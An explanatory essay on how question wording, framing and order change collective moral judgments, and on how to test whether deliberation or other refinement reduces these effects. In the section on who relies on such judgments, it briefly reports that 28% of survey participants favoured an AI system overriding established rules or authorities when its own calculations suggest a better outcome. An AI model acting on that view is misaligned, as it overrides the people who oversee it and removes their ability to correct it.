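# How question wording, framing and order change collective moral judgments, and how to test whether refinement helps

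## Wording, framing and order effects, and the claim that refinement reduces them

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question describes a case, when the facts of the case stay the same. The standard example is the disease problem, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read the outcomes as lives saved, and another group of 155 read the same outcomes as deaths.

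| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both versions offer the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 people in danger live, 400 die, so the sure option is the same in both. The gambles also match, because a 1/3 chance of saving everyone is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies, and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody is a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. Within each version, the sure option and the gamble have the same expected toll, since 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400 deaths. A person may reasonably prefer either certainty or a chance of saving everybody. But unless the two descriptions differ in some morally relevant way, anyone who favours the sure option in one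 should favour it in the other, as *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) explains.

The students did not do this. The framing shift, the difference between the shares choosing an option under two versions of a question, was 50 percentage points, which was enough to reverse the majority. A government that followed the students' vote would have adopted the safe programme after one questionnaire and the gamble after the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians, though the average effect that McDonald and colleagues find across published moral experiments is moderate at most.

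Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. When outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure option looks better. When they are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to the way two mountains can seem to change in relative height when seen from a new viewpoint. The reversal violates invariance, the principle that preferences should not reverse when the same options are described differently. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) treat invariance as a criterion of rational choice.

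### Equivalency frames, emphasis frames and order effects

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing that researchers had often conflated. An equivalency frame is one of two logically equivalent descriptions of the same facts, such as "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die". The two descriptions need not contrast gains with losses. In another epidemic question, Tversky and Kahneman found that most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. They then described the same choice in two stages. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and only in that case would people die, either 75 for certain or 100 with a probability of 80%. The overall probabilities were the same, since 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, but respondents now preferred to risk the 100 deaths, as if the virus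 were certain to be present.

Ordinary survey wording can work the same way. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. He accepts such pairs as equivalency frames only where the two wordings are clearly versions of the same question.

An emphasis frame is a description that stresses some relevant considerations over others, so two such frames do not say the same thing. For example, people's answers to the moral question of whether to permit a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether it is presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Support for spending on the poor rises when the question mentions helping poor people get ahead and falls when it mentions higher taxes. This is harder to call a mistake, because someone who had forgotten about the taxes has learned something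 relevant from the question. Druckman concludes from the literature that, apart from isolated cases of incompetence, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned manner. Emphasis frames still give a good deal of power to whoever writes the question, but a change of answer between two of them is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a change between two frames that say the same thing.

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the sequence in which questions, cases or options appear. In the classic survey example, 36% of Americans said that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it, compared with 73% of those who had just answered whether a Communist country should let in American reporters on the same terms. Druckman places this effect closer to emphasis framing than to equivalency framing, because the earlier question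 brings to mind a norm of evenhandedness that the later question, asked alone, does not.

Order also affects judgments about the hypothetical dilemmas of moral philosophy. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of scenarios on topics including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harm a person merely foresees is easier to justify than harm a person intends. The order changed the judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups by similar amounts.

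### Raw opinion, refinement and collective output

Raw opinion is the answers people give to a question without organised reflection, information or discussion. The term comes from the political scientist Fishkin's *Strategies of Public Consultation* (2006), which sorts methods of consulting the public by whom they consult and what sort of opinion they collect. A good poll chooses people well, by random sampling, but still records what Fishkin calls "top of the head" views. This is partly because a citizen with one vote among millions gains little by studying a complicated policy, so most people do not.

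Some of the opinions recorded in polls may not exist before the question is asked. Large percentages of Americans gave researchers their view of the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975". Twenty years later the *Washington Post* asked about repealing it, telling half the sample that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did. Fishkin interprets the replies as reactions to the name in the question. This matters for framing because a respondent with no settled view has little to react to except the wording.

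Refinement is any step added between raw opinion and the group's final output to improve that output, such as a period of reflection, expert input, a discussion, or a summary written by a person or a language model. Fishkin's definition is narrower. He counts opinion as refined only if it comes from deliberation that exposes people to a wide range of views, with sincere arguments and reasonably accurate information. Deliberative Polling, the method he originated, is designed to provide those conditions for a random sample.

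For example, *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum with six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, in which 503 people from the United States and India considered how AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) should behave. They received briefing materials that outside academics and non-profit organisations had vetted for balance, questioned experts, and talked in small groups online. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of agents taking on high-risk medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval.

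That last finding is a collective output, meaning whatever is recorded as the group's judgment. It can be a percentage, a majority verdict, a recommendation or a written statement. The distinction between the output and the opinions behind it matters because the output can change even when nobody's opinion does, for example when a summariser drops a minority's objection.

### Why a large group is no protection

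A larger sample does not cancel out wording effects, because a wording that everyone shares tends to push the total the same way however many people answer. Many other errors, such as misreading a question, ticking the wrong box or answering on a whim, do roughly cancel over thousands of respondents, because about as many push the total up as push it down.

In symbols, let each answer be the sum of the respondent's own view, a personal accident, and the push that the wording gives. For n respondents,

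average answer = average view + average push + random error,

and the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Nothing in the formula shrinks the average push.

Suppose that 54% of a population would approve of a policy under wording A and 44% under wording B, a framing shift of 10 points. A pollster puts each wording to a separate random sample of 10,000 people. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who approve and n is the sample size. Here it is about half a point, so 95% of such samples fall within about one point of the population's figure. One poll would show a clear majority in favour and the other a clear majority against, each with a margin of error of one point. Both margins are correct, because a margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the effect of wording.

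| Respondents per wording | Likely result, wording A | Likely result, wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44–64% | 34–54% |
| 1,000 | 51–57% | 41–47% |
| 10,000 | 53–55% | 43–45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53.9–54.1% | 43.9–44.1% |

With 100 respondents, the two ranges overlap, and a careful reader would hesitate to announce a verdict. With a million, each poll is precise to about a tenth of a point, and the two contradict each other. Giving each wording to half the sample helps somewhat, because the result, 49%, no longer depends on a single phrase. But it still depends on which two phrases the pollster chose and on the decision to weight them equally, and a different pair could easily have moved a figure this close to half above 50%.

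### Who relies on collective moral judgments

Governments have long consulted the public through polls, referendums and citizens' juries. Developers of AI systems now consult the public too, because they have to decide how a model should respond where people's values differ. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveys people about AI in its Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the British and American AI safety institutes among the project's users. In one survey result, 28% of participants favoured an AI system going against established rules or authorities when its own calculations point to a better outcome. That figure alone does not show how many would have rejected the reverse statement, that an AI should keep to the rules even then.

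OpenAI has used public input to change its rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is open to dispute. For each prompt they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, by having one of its models rank the same responses according to the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI adopted some of them. (The Spec has moved on since then: OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version in October 2026.)

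OpenAI's staff selected the prompts in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. It also acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, members of the same team (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria for a good response that participants had written or rated, about 15 per prompt on average. They also published a shorter version, produced by language models with human review, that keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that different prompts, populations and ways of aggregating lead to different criteria and scores.

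### The claim under test

OpenAI's stated remedy is more deliberation and more expert input before it makes more consequential changes. Many people would say the same. *What is Deliberative Polling?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, explains that participants answer the original questions again after deliberating, and that the changes represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people could become better informed and more engaged. If that is right, refined verdicts should depend more on the issue and less on wording, framing and order than raw verdicts do, which is the claim to test.

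A change of opinion during deliberation does not establish that deliberation reduces framing effects. In the polling example, discussion could move the people who read wording A from 54% to 60% in favour, and the people who read wording B from 44% to 38%. Both groups would have changed their opinions, but the framing shift would have grown from 10 points to 22.

There are decent psychological reasons to expect refinement to help. The most direct is that people may notice the other frame. In a group discussing the disease problem, only one member needs to point out that saving 200 means letting 400 die. An experiment about money by Tversky and Kahneman suggests how much noticing this could help. They asked 150 students to make two choices presented together, and 73% chose both a sure gain of $240 (over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000) and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (over a sure loss of $750).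 Combined, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other students saw the pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one.

So the error can disappear completely once people see the comparison. But the first set of students mostly failed to combine the two choices, even though their instructions encouraged it. Playing for real money did not eliminate the error in a separate group either. Trying harder may not be enough if people aren't shown the other description.

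Having to justify an answer should also help. People wouldn't cite the word "saved" as a reason for their answer, so those who expect to give reasons may look for ones that hold under either description. Information might also help, by giving people with no prior opinion something other than the wording to go on.

The main reason to doubt that refinement reduces framing effects is that the first frame also shapes the discussion. In the disease problem, a random group of twelve people who had read the "saved" version would contain, on average, between eight and nine supporters of the sure option, compared with between two and three in a group that had read the "die" version. If members mostly hear arguments from whichever side starts out larger, the two groups will hear opposing arguments, and discussion could push them further apart. The briefing materials may also repeat the original wording,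 which would expose people to the same frame again.

Justification can go wrong in a similar way, since people can find principles that suit the answer they have already given. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order in which philosophers read the scenarios affected how inclined they then were to endorse general moral principles. In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, framing and order effects were no smaller among participants who said they already knew about this type of framing effect or reported expertise on the issues in question.

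## Choosing question versions that ought to get the same answer

In a perturbation test, researchers ask the same question in versions that ought to get the same answer and measure how far the answers differ. Whether two versions ought to get the same answer is partly a moral question. If a researcher raises the number of workers on a railway track from 5 to 15 and more people then approve of diverting the train, the change in approval is a response to a fact about the case. McDonald and colleagues excluded such changes from their meta-analysis of moral framing.

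A difference in answers between versions counts as an error only if the versions are morally equivalent, meaning that they differ in nothing that bears on the right answer. Otherwise, comparing raw and refined opinion can make a mistake look like an improvement. Suppose two versions differ in some way that matters, and people answer them differently before a discussion but alike after it. The framing shift has shrunk, so the robustness gain (the size of the shift in raw opinion minus its size after refinement) is positive, even though the discussion has led people to overlook something relevant.

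Before the main experiment, a researcher should establish that the two versions of a question are equivalent. This involves checking the logic of both versions, finding out what readers infer from each, and then asking people who have seen both whether the difference should matter.

### Checking the logic

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. The simplest check is to list every outcome under each version, with its probability and the people it affects, and compare the lists. "85% of patients survive at least five years" and "15% die within five years" pass, because every patient does one or the other. Druckman also gives 5% unemployment and 95% employment as logically equivalent, but they pass only if both figures are percentages of the people who have a job or want one. A reader who takes "95% employment" to mean that 95% of all adults have jobs is judging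 a different situation from the one described by "5% unemployment".

Equal expected values don't guarantee that two versions of a question ought to get the same answer. McDonald and colleagues required the positive and negative versions of a scenario to have the same expected value, and two of them had to agree before a study was included. That is a sensible screen for a search that began with 3,613 articles. But the sure option and the gamble in the disease problem also have the same expected number of deaths, and they are still different options.

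### What readers take the numbers to mean

Two versions can pass the logical check and still give readers different beliefs about the facts. The best-known objection of this kind concerns the disease problem. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), the psychologist David Mandel argues that people often read a number as a minimum. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the first programme is better than the second, so someone who likes the first and rejects the second has made no mistake.

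Mandel tested this in an experiment, first published in 2014, that used a scenario in which 600 people were at risk in a war-torn region. After participants chose a plan, he asked how they had interpreted the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". Only those who read the number as a minimum showed the framing effect. This is decent evidence, but because participants gave their interpretation after choosing, some may have settled on the reading that made their choice look sensible.

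McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out the further difficulty that similar framing effects occur with gambles for money, where it is hard to believe that people read the stated amount of a sure gain or loss as a minimum.

Adding the word "exactly" rules out the "at least" reading without mentioning what happens to everyone else, so if Mandel is right, it should make the framing effect disappear. In his data, the share choosing the sure option was 58% in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version with the original wording, against 59% and 43% with "exactly". The shift halved, from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each condition the reduction was not statistically significant. Two behavioural scientists, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition. Their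 blog post *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) reports a strong framing effect even with the extra word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in class for years. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose to save 200 for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die for sure, a shift of 38 points. Mandel disputed the replication in a reply on his website, but these results make it unlikely that the "at least" reading explains most of the effect.

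The other test is to state both parts of the sure option's outcome, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. The usual wording accounts for all 600 people in the gamble but only some of them in the sure option. When Mandel added the missing part, the share of participants who read the number as a minimum fell to 24%, and the framing effect on choices disappeared. Several other small experiments had the same result.

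They now appear to have been too small. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four problems (a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire) and varied which halves of each option's description they read. The table shows four of his comparisons. "Good half" means the lives or assets that survive, or the chance that everything survives; "bad half" means the reverse.

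| What people read | Chose the gamble, gain version | Chose the gamble, loss version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording: half of the sure option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Both halves of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| Gain version: good half of the sure option, bad half of the gamble. Loss version: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
| Gain version: bad half of the sure option, good half of the gamble. Loss version: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

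Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the usual effect but left a shift of about 10 points, which is enough to flip a close vote. The bottom rows show that a researcher writing survey questions could produce a very large framing effect, or reverse its direction, by choosing which half of each option to leave out.

Stating both halves is an imperfect test of Mandel's argument because it clears up the ambiguity but also shows the reader the other frame, which ordinary theories of framing predict would reduce the effect too. The full description is still the safer choice for a perturbation test, since any shift that remains is harder to justify. That shift may understate how far people would move with the shorter wording that newspapers and pollsters use.

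An explanation for the numbers can influence readers as much as the numbers themselves. When Mandel told readers of the disease problem that only 200 vaccines would be available, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200. An earlier experiment that gave the same explanation had found no framing effect on choices. Before using any pair of moral scenarios, it is therefore worth asking a small pilot sample what they think each version means, including who else might live or die.

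### What readers infer from the choice of words

A second objection applies even when everyone reads the numbers correctly. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that logical equivalence is too weak a standard. They propose information equivalence, which holds between two descriptions only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

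Everyday descriptions often fail this test. A measuring cup with water up to the middle is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" and guesses that somebody has poured water out will usually be right. McKenzie and colleagues describe two related experiments about research teams. In the first, people playing supervisors gave a team a bigger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. In the second, Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a team to a manager, and the participants were more likely to give the number of successes if the team was strong. So the supervisors who responded to the positive description were using real evidence that the team was strong.

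If this is what happens, people should respond less to a frame when they have reason to distrust the speaker. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that the framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors rather than collaborators. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the description reduced the effect only occasionally. This second result suggests that telling poll respondents "a computer picked this wording at random" may not stop them from reading something into it.

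The argument works well for single descriptions, such as a survival rate or a team's record. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for the disease problem, where the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved, or both in terms of deaths. A listener might infer from a positive tone that the speaker is hopeful about the situation, but it is unclear why that tone would favour the safe programme over the gamble, and nobody seems to have established that it does.

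If readers could plausibly infer something from a question's wording, both versions should state the relevant background fact. For example, one version might ask whether a hospital should offer a treatment that 85% of patients survive, while the other says that 15% die. Readers of the first version may infer that 85% is better than usual. If both versions add that 80% of patients survive the standard treatment, readers no longer need to guess, and any remaining difference between the answers is better evidence of an error.

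What people infer from the wording also matters. A patient who gathers from a doctor's words that a treatment works unusually well has a reason to favour it, but a respondent who gathers from a pollster's words that the pollster approves of a policy has a much weaker reason to think the policy is right. Even if every respondent were reasonable to take the hint, the collective output would partly repeat the opinion of the person who wrote the question, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the public thinks.

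### Asking people who have seen both versions

Researchers who disagree about whether two versions of a question are equivalent can ask the respondents. Kahneman came to favour this approach. According to McKenzie and colleagues, he proposed that decision makers should consider both versions and then judge whether they differ enough to justify different choices. He and Tversky believed that people who noticed they had given conflicting answers wished they had been consistent, but they published only anecdotes about this, with no figures.

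In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, mixed in with others, then showed them each pair and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same. She called a framing effect "true" when people answered the versions differently but agreed afterwards that they shouldn't have. The disease problem was the clearest case, since 65% answered the two versions differently but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. Another problem asked how much students would pay for a beer on a hot beach if it came from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery. For that problem, 55% gave different prices and 60% said the two cases deserved different treatment, although economists might call the place of purchase irrelevant.

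Later results for the disease problem are more mixed. In two experiments Frisch published in 1993, 69% and 47% of the people who had shown the effect said both versions should be treated the same. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer the versions differently. The average was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side, and 1.3 among people who had answered differently themselves. Reading arguments on both sides barely changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, so they do not simply reflect confusion about the task. But people who have just given two different answers have a motive to call that reasonable.

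The way a researcher asks can also push people towards consistency. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) addressed this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, where they surveyed Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments. When a student's answers to two equivalent questions conflicted, they showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to make the same choice or different ones. They did the same for pairs of answers that already agreed, to see how often people would change an answer just because they were asked about it. Students who took part in two sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs, but only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. By the end of the second session, their rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. It did not fall for one principle, which the students apparently rejected, and a useful check should be able to reveal such a rejection.

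A similar check for moral questions would use a separate sample, so that people in the main experiment don't learn what it is about. Respondents in this sample would see both versions side by side and say whether a person could reasonably answer them differently, and why. Some pairs should differ in an obviously relevant way, such as 5 workers against 15, and others only in their layout. Respondents who treat all of these pairs alike are not paying attention. The reasons people give are more useful than the percentage who give each answer. If someone writes "The second plan might save more", the researcher needs to reword the scenario, whereas "It sounds worse" identifies nothing relevant to the right answer. Some respondents may not see that the versions match, and Sarah Fisher of University College London argues that such people may not be irrational when they answer differently.

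Respondents might also defend different answers because they have no settled ranking of the options. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the demand for consistency assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Moral values are often too imprecise for that, or they conflict, as with Sartre's student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. A person who has found no reason to put either option first does not choose wrongly by picking different options under different descriptions.

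A small improvement to one option can help to distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking. If someone is exactly indifferent between saving 200 people for certain and taking the gamble, raising the 200 to 210 should lead them to choose the certain option under either description. If they have no ranking, the extra ten lives may leave them just as undecided, and the wording could still determine their answer. Offering "I have no preference" as an answer is a cruder test. Both methods show whether a verdict based on such answers depends on mistakes or on the lack of a view, but neither makes the verdict more stable.

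### Forbid, allow and welfare

Classic survey experiments vary a good deal in how well they pass these checks. The wordings closest to equivalent are "forbid" and "not allow." According to CBS News, an experiment by the pollster Donald Rugg found that 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser also found a gap when they later asked about a Communist's speech in the 1970s.

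The 21-point difference implies that at least 21% of people would say no to both questions, which nobody could consistently do if "forbid" and "allow" were exact opposites. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, attributes this to how people translate an attitude into an answer. The leading hypothesis is that people with moderate views find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme, so they say no to whichever question they get. On this account, the two groups have similar attitudes, and neither question measures them more validly.

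It is fair to call this pair near-equivalent. A law must either permit a speech or prohibit it, so the two questions should get the same answer if they are about the law. If they are about attitudes, the answers can reasonably differ, because a person can be unwilling to endorse a speech and also unwilling to have the police stop it. The verdict did not flip in either experiment, since both of Rugg's figures are majorities and both of Schuman and Presser's are minorities. But a shift of more than 20 points would flip the verdict on any issue where opinion is reasonably close.

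"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are further apart. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the 1980s, it has used different labels for these problems in random parts of its sample. In the mid-1980s, about 25% said the country spent too little on welfare, while about 64% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. This difference of nearly 40 points turns a minority view into a majority one, and people often cite it as proof that public opinion is empty.

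That conclusion goes too far, because the labels can refer to different things. To many Americans, "welfare" means particular cash benefits and carries their reputation. "Assistance to the poor" can also cover food banks, medical care and help with housing, so someone may sensibly want more assistance and less welfare. The "assistance" label also mentions need, which is a moral reason to help, so the difference between the labels is partly one of emphasis framing. A fairer test of the word "welfare" would list the same programmes and eligibility rules under both labels.

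Druckman mentions another pair of wordings that differ in meaning more than they first appear to. At the start of the Gulf War, a majority of Americans preferred "to use military force", and a majority also preferred not "to engage in combat". These answers needn't contradict each other, because air strikes or a blockade would be a use of force that many people might not think of as combat.

### Forced choices and the Moral Machine

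The answer options are also part of a question. The Moral Machine website showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or a child. Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also showed weaker preferences based on other factors, including sex and social status.

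The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that characteristics such as age, gender and status should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option for the car to treat people equally, and most respondents chose to have the car ignore these characteristics. Bigman and Gray concluded that the Moral Machine's format had produced the apparent preference for inequality.

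Awad and colleagues defended their experiment in a published reply. There is a reasonable case for a forced choice, because a car that cannot save everyone must still take some path, and "treat them equally" does not by itself determine which. The forced format also leaves some room for equality, because the Moral Machine varied the characters and the car's default path at random. A visitor who always kept the car on course, whoever was in the way, would have added nothing to the average preference for the young. A preference did appear, which shows that many people use age when they must choose.

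But this does not show that they want cars to use it. Suppose that, of 100 people, 80 think age should be irrelevant, 16 would favour a child and 4 would favour an older person. With all three options available, 80% choose equality. If that option is removed and three-quarters of the 80 use the child's age as a tie-breaker, the child gets 16 + 60 = 76 votes. A journalist could then accurately report either that 80% of people reject discrimination by age or that 76% would spare the young, even though nobody had changed their mind.

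The two formats are therefore different questions, and people can legitimately answer them differently. It would be a mistake to treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age in unavoidable accidents. The Moral Machine results seem to count against that rule, while Bigman and Gray's results seem to support it. Researchers designing a survey to inform such a rule could first ask whether age should count at all, and then ask everyone whom to spare if nothing else distinguishes the two people. Respondents who think age should not count could then say so, even if they choose by age in the second question.

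### Which changes test for error

The same checks apply to the kinds of changes researchers commonly make to moral questions. The classifications below assume that the facts stay fixed and that a difference in answers exceeds the noise floor, which is how much answers change when people get the identical question again.

Negation needs care, both with people and in tests on language models. "It is permissible to divert the train" and "It is impermissible to divert the train" cannot both be false if the act has any moral status, but "You should divert it" and "You should not divert it" are both false if both choices are permissible. Changing the point of view can also change the question. Asking what *you* may do can bring in your own duties and relationships, and "What would you do?" asks for a prediction about behaviour rather than a moral judgment.

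| Perturbation | Example | Status of a changed answer | How to make the test stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | "200 saved" or "400 die" | Error if the versions are information-equivalent; otherwise ambiguous | State both halves of each outcome and any relevant background facts |
| Negation | "Permissible" or "impermissible"; "forbid" or "not allow" | Error for exact opposites; ambiguous for "forbid" and "not allow"; legitimate for "should" and "should not" | Define the terms, and allow a neutral answer |
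| Order of options | Sure programme listed first or second | Error, provided that the order doesn't imply a ranking or a default | Tell respondents that the order is random |
| Order of cases | A case that is easy to judge comes before or after a harder one | Ambiguous, since an earlier case can bring a relevant principle to mind | Show every case first, then let people revise all their answers |
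| Point of view | "May you divert the train?" or "May a stranger divert it?" | Ambiguous; legitimate if the agents have different duties | Give both agents the same role, knowledge and relationships |
| Extra option | Adding "treat them equally" to a choice of whom to spare | Legitimate if people choose the new option; ambiguous if they switch between the old ones | Ask separately about the new option and the original pair |

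## Measuring how far raw moral opinion moves

If rewording a question moves raw answers by only 3 points, a discussion that removed the effect completely would look much like one that did nothing. So before testing whether refinement helps, a researcher needs to know how far rewording moves raw answers, and how much of that movement would have happened even if people had answered the same question again.

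### The average effect

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in all. Each experiment compared answers to positive and negative versions of a moral scenario. When separate groups read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answers within a group. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, d = 0.50 means the averages differ by one point.

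Converting d into percentages for a yes-or-no question takes an assumption. Suppose that everyone leans towards yes or no to some degree, that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that people say yes when their leaning passes a certain threshold. A change of wording slides the whole curve along by d standard deviations. If the two versions end up equally far on either side of an even split,

framing shift = 2Φ(d/2) − 1,

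where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For d = 0.50, Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so 60% say yes to one version and 40% to the other.

| Estimate | d | Shares saying yes, near an even split | Framing shift | Shares saying yes, if one version gets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published experiments | 0.50 | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 90% and 78% |
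| After correction for publication bias | 0.22 | 54% and 46% | 9 points | 90% and 86% |

By the same conversion, the 72% and 22% in the original disease problem correspond to a d of about 1.4, nearly three times the published average. Even an effect the size of the table's lower estimate would reverse the majority view on a closely divided issue, but neither estimate is nearly large enough to do so where nine in ten people agree.

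The lower estimate allows for experiments that nobody published. Small experiments give more scattered results than large ones, but the scatter should be roughly symmetrical around the average. In the published data, small experiments with small effects were scarce, and some results clustered just inside the usual 5% threshold for significance. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many results are missing and adds mirror images of the most extreme ones until the scatter is symmetrical. It added 93 results, over a quarter of the final total, and the average fell to 0.22.

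That correction may be too large. It assumes that the lopsided scatter comes from missing studies, but small experiments could also have larger effects for other reasons, such as more striking scenarios. The method is also less reliable when the true effects vary a lot. DeKay's experiment was much too large for this kind of bias to explain its results, which are equivalent to a d of about 0.65 with the usual wording and about 0.3 with complete descriptions. So for problems of this type, 0.22 looks low unless the wording is unusually careful.

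The variation between studies matters more than the exact average. McDonald and colleagues report an I² of 80%, meaning that about four-fifths of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. When opinion is split almost evenly, that range runs from a 5-point shift in the opposite direction to a shift of more than 40 points.

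The obvious differences between studies explain little of this. The average effect was 0.51 for scenarios about life and death and 0.43 for others, and 0.52 for students and 0.46 for everyone else, but neither difference was statistically significant. Experiments online and in person gave almost identical results. The original disease problem produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46), but 91 of the 127 other results came from modified versions of the same problem, with a different disaster or a different number of lives. About 85% of all the results came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

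The meta-analysis is therefore a good guide to that family of problems but a poor guide to questions such as whether an AI system should report a user to the police. Some changes of wording also have only small effects. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found this when they had people judge 15 moral scenarios using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". To test whether refinement makes a verdict more robust, a researcher has to measure the raw shift on the question at hand.

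### What a framing shift shows about individuals

Philosophers disagree about what these results mean for the reliability of moral judgment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later became one of the authors of the meta-analysis, argues that they undermine moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need independent confirmation.
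2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and people ought to know it.
4. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need independent confirmation.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts the first premise but argues that the second is too strong, because almost no way of forming beliefs, including eyesight, is perfectly reliable. She argues that reliability depends on how likely a person is to have answered differently under the other frame, and proposes estimating this from the framing shift.

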